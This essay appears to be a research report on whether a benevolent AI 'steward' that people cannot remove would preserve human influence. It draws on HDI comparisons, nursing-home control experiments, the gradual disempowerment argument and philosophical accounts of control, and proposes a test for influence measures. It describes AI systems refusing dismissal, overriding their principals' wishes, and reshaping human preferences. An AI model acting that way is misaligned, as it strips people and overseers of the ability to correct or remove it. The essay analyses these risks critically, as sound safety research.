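The HDI scores health by life expectancy, on a scale from 20 to 85 years. The education score is the average of two shares: children's expected years of schooling out of 18, and adults' actual years out of 15. Income is scored on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $75,000, so an extra thousand dollars raises a poor country's score more than a rich one's. Kuwait scores about 0.93 for health, 0.70 for education and 0.96 for income, and Sri Lanka about 0.89, 0.72 and 0.75. Nearly all of Kuwait's lead therefore comes from income. With Sri Lanka's income and its own life expectancy and schooling, Kuwait would have an HDI of about 0.78, almost the same as Sri Lanka's.

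Most of Kuwait's income comes from oil, which its rulers can sell without needing much work or tax from their citizens. A government that lives on oil can afford to be generous and does not have to bargain with the people who benefit. Kuwait is a useful comparison for AI because the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that governments living on the work of machines would be in much the same position.

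Kuwait's national income per person is also misleading because it divides the oil money evenly among all residents. Most of them are foreign workers, who have almost no prospect of citizenship and receive much less from the state than citizens do. Unlike the Kuwaiti state, a benevolent steward would by definition look after everybody.

Kuwait is an unusual case. *तरक्की की रेस में आइसलैंड बना बॉस* (Pandey, 2026) lists the eleven places in the top ten of the new HDI, where Belgium and Ireland tie for tenth. V-Dem ranks ten of them among the 26 most democratic countries. The exception is Hong Kong, which ranks fourth for human development and 158th for electoral democracy.

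Welfare and influence usually go together. A high HDI like Hong Kong's is weak evidence that people can safely do without a say. Hong Kong's political freedoms shrank mainly after 2020, but most of the adults whose schooling the index counts had finished school long before that. Even if losing those freedoms eventually made people worse off, the index might take many years to fall.

Kuwait's rulers are very unlike an AI that nobody can remove. They die, as emirs did in 2020 and 2023. One emir dissolved parliament in 1986, but he needed his subjects' support when Iraq occupied the country in 1990, and he promised from exile to restore parliament. Kuwaitis voted again in 1992. In 2006, the elected parliament voted an ailing emir out of office days after he took the throne. In 2011, protesters stormed the parliament building, and the prime minister, a member of the ruling family, resigned soon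 afterwards. In May 2024, another emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Kuwaitis have regained some influence because their rulers sometimes needed them, but an AI that ran the economy and the police by itself might never need anyone. V-Dem's electoral index captures elections better than street protests, so it probably understates Kuwaitis' influence.

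Sri Lankans have far more influence by V-Dem's measure, but it has not kept them prosperous. Their government defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022, and mass protests drove President Gotabaya Rajapaksa from office that July. According to Battinews, the country's HDI is still below the 0.782 it reached in 2020, and its world ranking has fallen 13 places since then. Voters were still able to elect a president in 2024 from outside the parties that had long governed the country.

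People without much say may still trust the people in charge. BTI's *Overview United Arab Emirates*, one of a series of country assessments by the German foundation Bertelsmann, describes high trust in state institutions in another Gulf monarchy, along with "no moves toward democratization". V-Dem gives the Emirates 0.10 for electoral democracy. Some of that trust may be caution about what to tell strangers in an autocracy, and some may well be real, because the state has given its citizens a great deal. Either way, trust reflects what people think of their rulers, while their influence depends on what they could do if they changed their minds.

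### Plants and film nights

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's well-known experiment on care and choice, published in 1976 as *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged*, compared two floors of a Connecticut nursing home whose residents had similar health and backgrounds. The home's administrator gave a talk on each floor. He told the 47 residents on one floor that it was up to them how to arrange their rooms and spend their time, and that they should speak up if they wanted something changed. They could choose a plant to look after and which of two evenings to watch a film. He told the 44 residents on the other floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy. The staff gave each of them a plant, which the nurses would water, and told them which evening their film was.

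Residents on both floors had much the same comforts. Three weeks later, nurses who did not know the purpose of the experiment judged that 93% of the residents on the first floor had improved overall, and that 71% of those on the second had become more debilitated.

Rodin and Langer (1977) reported in *Long-Term Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention with the Institutionalized Aged* that the residents with more choice were still doing better eighteen months later. Seven of the 47 had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor (30%). The difference in deaths made the study famous, but it is weak evidence. In 1978, the journal corrected the test statistic for the difference from 3.14 to 1.74, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. If the talks had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve.

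Even the corrected figure is calculated as though Langer and Rodin had assigned residents to the two conditions individually. They assigned whole floors, so a better nurse or a bad infection on one floor could have produced the gap, and two floors are too few to rule that out. The nurses' ratings have the same weakness.

The experiment also concerns a different kind of control from the one people would lose to a steward. Langer and Rodin's residents made decisions about their own rooms, plants and evenings, and Tegmark's benevolent dictator leaves people free to make such choices. None of the residents gained the power to replace the administrator or change how he ran the home. If the result is sound, it suggests that a sensible steward would let people make everyday choices for themselves. It doesn't show how people fare when they have plenty of private choice but no public influence.

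Richard Schulz (1976) tried to separate control from something that usually comes with it. In *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged*, he divided about forty residents of a retirement home into four groups. College students visited three of the groups:

- The first group decided when the students came and how long they stayed.
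- The second had no such choice but knew when to expect them.
- The third received visits of the same length and frequency without warning.
- The fourth received no visits.

The first two groups did better than the others on measures of health and morale, with no clear difference between the two. Knowing what was coming seems to have helped as much as deciding it. This weakens the experiments as evidence against a steward, because a steward could be perfectly predictable.

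Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the same people 24, 30 and 42 months after the study ended. They reported in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978) that the two groups that had gained from the visits declined sharply once the visits stopped, while the two that had not gained stayed about the same. Langer and Rodin's residents may have kept their gains because they could go on making choices after the researchers left, whereas Schulz's residents lost their visitors. But with around ten people in each of Schulz's groups, a few illnesses could have produced the whole pattern.

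If the pattern is real, losing something good can be worse than never having had it. The first generation under a steward would lose a say in public life that they were used to, while their grandchildren would never have had one and might be quite content. That would be a good sign for the grandchildren's welfare, but they would have no more influence than their grandparents were left with.

### Paying to decide

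In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz used an experiment to test whether people want control for its own sake, and not only because they expect to do better with it.

Each pair of participants had a principal and an agent. Whoever held the decision right chose between two projects, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent, and then decided how much costly effort to put in. More effort made success more likely. The principal began with the right and could keep it or hand it to the agent. Before finding out what the agent would do, she stated the lowest level of effort from the agent at which she would hand it over. At exactly that level, she should be indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up.

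Each option now amounts to a lottery with known prizes and probabilities. Bartling and colleagues later offered the principals both lotteries again, with no projects to choose and nobody in charge, and found the smallest certain payment each principal would accept in place of each lottery. A principal who cared only about results would value both equally, because she had already shown that she was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. If she valued the lottery from delegating more, she had needed extra compensation to give up the right to decide.

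Suppose a principal is indifferent between keeping control of a decision and delegating it. When the decision right is no longer at stake, she values the lottery she got by keeping control at 150 points and the one she got by delegating at 175. The right must therefore have been worth 25 points to her. I made up these point values, but their ratio matches the average result, in which the delegated lottery was worth 16.7% more than the lottery with control. A large majority of the principals valued the right for its own sake.

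The method's main strength is that it rules out the usual explanations for holding on to control. Any distrust of the agent or overconfidence in her own choices affects only which lotteries the principal compares, and any dislike of risk affects how she values both.

David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler found something similar with different methods in *The Control Premium* (2014). They let people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Participants bet on themselves more often than their stated beliefs about who would be right justified. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

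*Freedom, Power and Interference*, by Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel, reports an experiment designed to test whether the reason was wanting to make the choice, wanting power over somebody else or not wanting somebody else to interfere. Dislike of interference mattered most. That is close to what Pettit's followers care about, although it shows only that many people share the feeling, not that they are right to. It is also unclear whether people would feel the same about a machine. The interfering party in these experiments was another person, and people may mind less when the decision comes from something they don't regard as a rival.

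A premium of 16.7% is substantial, but a steward could offer far more. Someone who would refuse to give up control for a 10% rise in income might do so for a cure for cancer and a life without work. The experiments cannot show whether people would accept such an offer, because participants risked only modest sums of money and nobody gave up a right permanently.

The principal also had complete control of her decision, whereas a voter has a tiny share of control over a very large decision. Even someone who would pay a lot to choose her own job might therefore pay little to keep her vote, or she might pay more if she thinks of the vote as protecting everybody. Under a steward, people mostly lose their say in collective decisions, which Bartling and colleagues did not study.

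### Would people hand decisions to an AI?

Surveys have measured attitudes to AI directly, although usually to an AI with much less power than a steward. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various matters, and published the answers in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Most people accepted AI in forecasting the weather and searching for financial crimes. But 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds wanted it to play none in judging whether two people could fall in love. About six in ten said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

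Americans therefore seem happy to use AI for technical work but unwilling to involve it in the most personal decisions. Their answers do not show whether they think AI would make those decisions badly or believe people should make them even if AI would do it well. Only the second reason would still apply to a benevolent steward, which by definition would get most things right.

For *European Tech Insights 2021*, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries more directly about government. It found that 51% favoured reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents opposed the idea. The survey predates ChatGPT, so few respondents had used a capable AI system, and some may simply have been expressing their opinion of politicians.

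Even taken at face value, the result shows support for delegation that people can revoke, not for a steward. An algorithm with some of the seats in a parliament can lose a vote, and the remaining members could abolish its seats the following year. Someone could consistently favour that while being horrified by Tegmark's dictator. To learn what people think of a steward, a survey would have to describe an AI that governs well, will go on doing so, and can never be dismissed. The answers would still be guesses, made by people who have always lived under governments that other people could bring down.

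## Would a steward stay benevolent, and could people take control back?

Kuwait's exiled emir promised to restore parliament when he needed his subjects' support against Iraq. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that societies treat their people well in large part because they need them, and that AI could remove this need. If they are right, people who live well without influence may eventually live badly.

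### Looked after because needed

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, able and fairly willing.
3. If machines take over the work and thought, both reasons weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
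4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can turn money into favourable laws, and the laws into more money.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that dependence on human work has done more than voting to keep states responsive. People overlook this dependence because they have never seen a society without it.

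Their economic example is a cup of coffee, which a customer can buy because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay and somebody pays her to work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. If machines did the work, most people would lose their main income, and businesses would have less reason to make things for them.

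Culture has depended on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined the communities that held it therefore tended to die out with them. AI systems could pass ideas to one another without that limit.

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and it meant soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and ran an automated police force would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to an oil state.

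Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would solve the economic problem by making people depend entirely on the state, just when the state no longer depended on them. A stewardship could begin this way, as a welfare programme that most people voted for.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer and safer while their share of control shrinks. Crime falls, public services improve, and the state may look "even benevolent". In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich on paper. Kulveit and colleagues present the second as a more extreme version of the first but do not show that one must lead to the other.

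Decades of oil money have not ended the Kuwaiti state's generosity to its citizens, which suggests that the move from the first to the second need not be quick. But Kuwait is only a partial test, because its rulers still need some people.

### Kindness that does not depend on need

The argument concerns institutions that treat people well because they have to, whereas a steward would do so because their welfare is one of its goals. It would look after people who contributed nothing, as parents look after a severely disabled child. So the third step alone gives no reason to expect a steward's care to fade.

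The difficulty returns if the steward has rivals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will lose out to those who do not. A steward that spends much of its resources on people could fall behind an AI that spends nothing on them. Tegmark's benevolent dictator avoids this by forbidding anyone to build a competitor. A steward that governed one country among many would not have this protection, and might have to choose between caring for its people and surviving.

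A steward could also be mistaken, and it would correct only the mistakes it recognised. Elected governments often misjudge what people need too, but voters can punish them whether or not the government sees its error.

The risk that something goes wrong adds up over time, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each decade that the steward's care fails, whatever happened before. The chance that it still cares after *n* decades is

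0.99^*n*

If a steward's care has a 1% chance of failing each decade, the chance that it never fails is about 90% over a century and 37% over a thousand years. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance that it never fails is about 98%. These figures are illustrations, and nobody knows which pattern a real machine would follow. People who can dismiss their rulers may get bad governments far more often than once in a thousand years, but they can survive many such failures because they can replace those governments.

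### Would a caring AI protect its own care?

Hinton expects most AI mothers to keep their maternal instinct because they would not want people to die. An AI able to rewrite itself would presumably judge any change by what it already wanted. If it wanted people to live, it would keep that desire because it would see that losing it could lead to their deaths. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), Hinton made the case again at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, calling for a commitment that would last even if AI systems could modify their own programming.

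This is a good reason to expect that a caring AI would not discard its care on purpose. It could still lose that care by accident, through damage or a flaw in a successor it designed. Its idea of what is good for people might also change. It could decide that people flourish best when calm, and sedate them, while still believing that it cared about them.

Hinton also speaks only of "most" AI mothers. At a conference in Toronto, he proposed that the caring ones would protect people from the rest, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. People's safety would then depend on the caring AIs remaining stronger than the others, even though looking after everyone would use some of their resources.

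Hinton's argument assumes an AI that already cares about people, but as IBTimes UK notes, researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first. Hinton called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, leave out how societies respond. He says these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and that people in them slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

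Jedlička doubts this because workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules to protect their work. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, because laws and institutions differ so much between the European Union, China and the United States.

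People's expectations can also change what happens. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of superhuman AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A widely shared fear of losing control might therefore prevent that from happening.

Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička thinks they assume this too readily. But his own examples are not very reassuring, since he grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that people could lose control for good even while living peacefully with AI.

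His argument is strongest for the period before a steward takes over, when workers can still strike and governments still need votes. It is weaker once a steward is in charge, because he expects the fiercest opposition from people who have lost jobs or status without compensation, and a steward would meet everyone's material needs.

The remaining motive for taking control back is the dislike of having somebody else run your life. Jedlička draws on reactance theory, according to which people who see a threat to a freedom they value feel driven to restore it. He suggests that some people would resist AI systems that acted like caregivers, while others would grow attached to them. He cites a 2026 experiment in which children bonded strongly within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Reactance also requires people to value the freedom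 and notice the threat, and people born under a steward might do neither.

### Forgetting how to run things

Even a steward willing to step down would need people able to govern in its place. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that as machines take over more work, people may lose the knowledge needed to maintain their civilisation, a problem he calls enfeeblement. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, quotes Russell's image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

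The supply of people with these skills could shrink before machines can fully replace them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have little reason to spend years learning a job they expect a machine to take over. The loss of human experts would make a society still more reliant on machines.

Russell's remedy is a culture that prizes autonomy, agency and ability. B. Scot Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley, welcomes this but thinks that it misses the main danger, which is that people may lose their capacity to care about things. By care he means being involved in something that matters to you, whether or not it is good. He remarks that drug cartels care about their business as much as doctors' charities do. He describes four skills that caring requires and explains how AI could weaken them:

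- Receptivity is being open to things that unexpectedly strike you as important. A system that always offers a menu of options matched to your tastes leaves less room for it.
- Articulation is finding words for a vague sense that something is wrong. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women organise against treatment that had been hard to name. People who let AI write their arguments may never work out what they think.
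- Commitment under uncertainty is staking yourself on a person or project without guarantees. A system that always recommends the safest choice gives you no practice at it.
- Coordination is making requests and promises, and holding one another to them. If AI handles the scheduling and the messages, people may stop doing this for themselves.

If Rousse is right, enfeeblement does more damage than Russell feared. People who had forgotten how to run a power grid could learn again, perhaps with the steward's help, but they would not try if they no longer cared who ran it. Mill made a similar prediction about subjects of a good despot, but he blamed their lack of power, while Rousse blames a lack of chances to practise. A steward could provide those chances by leaving people to run their own theatres, clubs and festivals, though nobody knows whether this would prepare them to run a country.

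Rousse offers a philosophical argument and no experiments, so his prediction remains untested. He also borrows the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that good caregivers help the person they care for become independent. This standard is awkward for Hinton's proposal. Human mothers usually expect their children to run their own lives one day, but one of Hinton's slides in Toronto described AI mothers who want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential".

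Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) raised an early version of the worry about agency in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They consider AI that does what people intend and seeks no power for itself, which many safety researchers treat as the goal. Such a system can satisfy people either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to provide. They argue that a system built only to fulfil human preferences will tend to change them, even though nobody designed it to take control away.

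They illustrated the danger with simulations in which a learning system recommended actions to people. They report that the system could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than others. Simulated people are much simpler than real ones, so this shows only that the effect is possible.

If such an effect occurred under a steward, the steward could faithfully give people what they asked for and find them delighted, because it had shaped their requests. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that designers should make preserving human agency a separate goal, even at some cost to economic output. But they would increasingly rely on AI systems to judge whether people's agency was at risk. If people could not overrule that judgement, they would still depend on a steward, now to protect their agency.

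### Low influence now and permanent loss

These arguments concern both how little influence people have at a given time and whether they can ever get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the two. It counts permanent human disempowerment among three existential outcomes, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic means of restoring it. The paper notes that people in this condition could be numerous and prosperous.

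Their first quantity, *H*, describes people's agency at a particular time, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence). By agency they mean a practical ability, exercised through institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This is close to what this report means by influence.

Their second quantity, *Q*, is a forecast. It is the probability that people will avoid permanent loss of agency, given some hazardous process such as the steady transfer of decisions to AI:

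*Q* = P(no permanent loss | the process)

The probability of permanent loss is therefore 1 − *Q*, so a low *Q* means permanent loss is likely. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no values to either quantity and give no method for measuring them. The invented values below show how the two can diverge.

| Society | Agency now (*H*) | Chance of avoiding permanent loss (*Q*) | Chance of permanent loss (1 − *Q*) |
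|---|---|---|---|
| An AI holds emergency powers that lapse after ten years, and people keep up their skills | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A steward governs and nobody can remove it | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Voters still choose their government, but AI is taking over the economy, the police and the law | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

People in the first two societies have equally little say today, but only those in the second have probably lost it for good. The voters in the third have the most influence now, but they have more reason to worry than people living under the emergency powers.

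Neither quantity can prove that a loss is permanent. A low *Q* is a judgement about the future and may be wrong, and failing to recover by a certain date does not show that recovery is impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki require an explanation of why every realistic way to recover has closed.

For a steward, that means considering revolt, breakdown, outside help and a voluntary handover. An AI that people could remove just by asking would not be a steward. But a steward might plan to step down once it judged people ready. *Q* could then be high even with *H* close to zero, though people would have only the steward's word that it would step down.

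Sienicki and Sienicki also show how easily a risk assessment could overlook such a society. Let *E* mean that any of the three existential outcomes occurs, and *C* that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

A permanent stewardship that people drifted into peacefully falls entirely under the last term. Anyone who estimated only the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of failing to recover from it would leave it out.

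### When a measure of influence gives a warning

If welfare depends on influence, a fall in influence should come before a fall in welfare, and measuring influence would give people time to act. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages first rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Wages alone would give little warning of the collapse, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues want indicators of human influence as well as the usual economic statistics.

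The warning is useful only if it comes while people can still respond. Once a steward was firmly in charge, a measure might correctly show that people had no influence, but they could no longer act on it. The measure therefore has to detect influence as it declines, or estimate the chance of permanent loss while present influence is still high. A measure of present agency alone would give the third society in the table above a reassuring 0.8.

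If a steward's kindness does not depend on needing people and would last, the fall in human influence is not a sign of worse to come. Sparrow would still want to know about the fall, but someone who values influence only for what it brings would have no use for measuring it. That person would have to be sure the kindness would last, though, and nobody could be sure of that while people were still deciding whether to hand over power.

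## How can a stewardship scenario be turned into a test of a measure?

People deciding whether to accept a steward need to know how much influence they would lose, whether or not its care would last. One way to check a measure of influence is to apply it to imagined societies where the answer is fairly clear, as a technician checks a thermometer in melting ice.

Some collections of scenarios already treat influence and welfare separately. Globaia's *How It Could Go* charts 34 possible futures by how much control humans keep and by their wellbeing. But whoever drew the chart had to decide how much control people keep in each future before placing it. Tegmark's twelve scenarios, which Conn summarised, also differ in ways that have little to do with influence, such as who owns property and how much technology survives. A test should compare a smaller set of societies with fewer differences between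 them.

### The five cases

1. Self-government. People run their society and no AI is in charge. They elect and dismiss governments, and what they choose as voters, workers and customers changes what happens. They live modestly.
2. Revocable delegation. AI does most of the work, including most of the administration, and people live very well. They can overrule the AI or remove it. They have overruled it several times, and they could manage without it.
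3. Obedient steward. AI does the work and carries out whatever people collectively ask, and they live very well. It refuses only to give up its position or accept limits on its power, and nobody can make it do either.
4. Caretaker. AI does the work and acts on its own reading of people's interests, and they live very well. It listens to them but does not give way when it thinks they are wrong. Nobody can overrule or remove it.
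5. Harmful ruler. AI runs the society for its own purposes. People are poor, ill and afraid, they have no say, and they cannot remove it.

| Case | Welfare | Who acts? | Who decides? | Can people remove the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | Modest | People | People | No AI governs |
| Revocable delegation | High | Mostly AI | People | Yes |
| Obedient steward | High | AI | People, while the AI obeys | No |
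| Caretaker | High | AI | AI, for people's good | No |
| Harmful ruler | Low | AI | AI, for its own ends | No |

The whole population makes requests of the obedient steward by equal vote. This matters because an AI can serve one person faithfully while harming another. Experiments in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) show that a well-meaning personal assistant can significantly reduce a bystander's control over their surroundings. Giving equal weight to the user's and the bystander's control greatly reduced the problem, but left the user significantly worse off.

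None of the AIs deceives people about who governs or changes what people want to make them easier to satisfy. A real steward might do either, but including either in the test would make it hard to tell which feature of the society had affected a measure's score.

People who move from revocable delegation to the obedient steward lose the power to remove the AI. If they move on to the caretaker, they also lose the power to have their wishes carried out. Under the harmful ruler, they have no less say than under the caretaker, but they are much worse off. Self-government and revocable delegation differ in who does the work and how well people live, but people decide in both.

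### The order a measure must produce

A measure of influence should give self-government and revocable delegation similar scores. It should also give the caretaker and the harmful ruler similar scores, and the caretaker should score clearly lower than revocable delegation.

"Similar" and "clearly below" depend on the units. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, do not calibrate their scale of human agency, so a gap of 0.2 on it has no fixed meaning. It is safer to compare the gaps with one another. Let *S*, *R*, *C* and *H* be a measure's scores for self-government, revocable delegation, the caretaker and the harmful ruler, with higher scores meaning more influence. The measure passes if

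*R* − *C* > 2 × |*S* − *R*|

*R* − *C* > 2 × |*C* − *H*|

The drop in score from revocable delegation to the caretaker must be more than twice the difference between the two societies where people decide, and more than twice the difference between the two where they have no say. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the result. The factor of two guarantees that both societies where people decide score above both of the others. With any smaller factor, a measure could pass even if it gave the harmful ruler a higher score than self-government.

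A measure with scores *S* = 0.80, *R* = 0.75, *C* = 0.10 and *H* = 0.05 passes easily, because the drop from *R* to *C* is 0.65 and the other two gaps are 0.05 each. Suppose a welfare index like the HDI instead gives self-government 0.6, revocable delegation and the caretaker 0.9 each, and the harmful ruler 0.2. The index fails because the drop is zero. It also ranks the caretaker well above self-government.

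Changing the index's ingredients or their weights would not help, because a score that depends only on welfare must be the same for two societies with equal welfare, and revocable delegation and the caretaker have equal welfare by design. A defender of welfare measures might object that their welfare could not really be equal because people would resent the caretaker, and this may be true of the first generation. But an index that detected the caretaker through resentment would measure how much people minded their loss of influence, so it would detect the caretaker less well as they got used to it.

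Requiring revocable delegation to score close to self-government prevents the opposite mistake of counting any use of AI as a loss of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules and objectives. They do not think meaningful agency requires people to supervise every action or understand every part of a system. But they warn that formal authority can persist after effective influence has disappeared. The revocable delegation scenario therefore specifies that people have actually overruled their AI and could manage without it.

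*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that handing decisions to an aligned AI could increase "our effective control of the situation". This is plausible if people can revoke the delegation. A town with a better engineer is more likely to get the bridge it votes for, so a measure may reasonably score revocable delegation a little above self-government. The caretaker, however, would build a good bridge wherever it thought best, and calling that effective control would make the phrase mean little more than welfare.

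### Is the caretaker really close to the harmful ruler?

It may seem perverse to give a society of healthy, contented people nearly the same score as a society of frightened and hungry ones. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows why the answer depends on what one means by disempowerment. He distinguishes three kinds:

- Domination is being under somebody's illegitimate power.
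- Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a good life, for example by finding food and shelter or forming friendships.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The harmful ruler incapacitates people and the caretaker does not. Both disenfranchise them. On the republican view, both also dominate them.

Bales assumes for his argument that AI systems do not care about human flourishing. The caretaker does care, so its subjects can lose their say in how civilisation develops without losing the means to live well. On a measure of incapacitation, the caretaker would score far above the harmful ruler, so the measure would fail the test. It would still measure something important, but not people's influence over society, the loss of which is closest to what Bales calls disenfranchisement.

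Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows from the philosopher Amy Allen the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the team. The coach is more like the AI in revocable delegation than like the caretaker, because the players can presumably quit or complain to the club. The caretaker could be described in the same terms as the coach, but nobody can leave its rule or appeal against its decisions.

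The test allows the caretaker's score to differ slightly from the harmful ruler's. People can sometimes change the caretaker's mind by telling it something it did not know, so they have slightly more influence than they would under a ruler that ignores them.

### Where the obedient steward belongs

Suppose a large majority of people want to drive their own cars again, even though the AI's vehicles kill far fewer people. Under self-government, they change the law. Under revocable delegation, the AI may warn against it, but people can insist. The obedient steward also brings the cars back. The caretaker refuses and explains why, and the harmful ruler ignores them.

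The next year, they vote to dismiss the AI, but only the people in revocable delegation succeed. The obedient steward carries on as before, bringing its people whatever else they ask for.

The obedient steward resembles revocable delegation in the vote on cars and the caretaker in the vote on dismissal. Which of the two it should be grouped with depends on the theory of influence behind the measure.

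| Theory | What it asks about the obedient steward | Which case it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on choices | Would something else happen if people asked for something else? | Revocable delegation |
| Likelihood, as in Carter and Kramer's account of freedom | How likely is the AI to refuse? | Revocable delegation, if refusal is very unlikely |
| Non-domination | Could the AI refuse whenever it liked? | Caretaker |
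| Guaranteed value | What is the best result a person can secure by their own choices, whatever the AI does? | Caretaker |
| Bales's disenfranchisement | Do humans still shape civilisation? | Revocable delegation, while the AI obeys |

Those who think an obedient steward preserves its subjects' influence can point to everything that changes when the subjects change their minds. Their opponents can reply that these changes all depend on a machine that could stop obeying tomorrow. Both sides could be right about how the society works and still disagree about whether a power that depends on someone else's continued cooperation belongs to the person who uses it.

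Part of the disagreement may be about time. Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities, agency now and the chance of avoiding permanent loss. The obedient steward could come close to revocable delegation on the first and close to the caretaker on the second.

The obedient steward's score can therefore fall anywhere from the caretaker's score up to the score for revocable delegation. A score above that range would imply that people gain influence by losing the power to dismiss their AI, and a score below it would imply that people have less influence when an AI carries out their wishes than when it overrides them. Where the score falls within the range shows which theory of influence the measure is based on, even if its designers never stated one.

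### Setting and resetting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that most writers on losing control to AI do not first say what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to attain them reliably. They describe humanity's control as its "collective capacity to set and reset goals that determine what future it inhabits".

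By their account, whoever is in control must be able to:

- set goals, and change them when circumstances change
- sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over
- cope with whatever gets in the way
- keep the goals of subordinates roughly in line with their own

Their example for humanity is the ozone layer. People noticed that it was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and enforced the ban, and the layer is gradually recovering.

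People who govern themselves have control in this sense, even though they often fail. Chin and colleagues require goals to be plausible, but they don't require people to achieve every one. They also require reliability, so people in a poor, badly organised democracy have less control than people in a capable one.

People in revocable delegation have control too. For Chin and colleagues, people can have control without controlling AI directly, just as a delivery company can control when parcels arrive without steering its trucks. They advise organisations to give AI systems more responsibility step by step, to demote or dismiss systems that do worse than what they replaced, and to keep a fallback. A society that followed this advice would look much like revocable delegation.

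Under the harmful ruler, people can want food and safety but have no reliable way to get them, so they are not in control. The caretaker's subjects get both, but Chin and colleagues do not count attaining a goal as control if people would attain it without doing anything. They point out that nobody controls the sunrise, however reliably it comes. The caretaker's subjects would likewise get medicine whether or not they asked for it, and no amount of asking would get them the cars. Chin and colleagues also accept that losing control need not cause harm, giving the example of a patient in a coma, who cannot set goals but does not necessarily suffer. Their definition therefore puts the caretaker near the harmful ruler, as the test requires.

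The obedient steward is harder to classify. Chin and colleagues allow that someone can control one goal and not another, so the steward's subjects would control whether they have cars but not who governs them. They say that losing control in one area need not affect the rest unless that area is critical, as when a government falls because it cannot win a vote of confidence. The two sides dispute whether dismissing the AI is critical in this way. Requiring control to be reliable does not settle the dispute either, because Chin and colleagues let the meaning of "reliable" depend on the context. It could mean a perfect record of obedience or a guarantee of future obedience.

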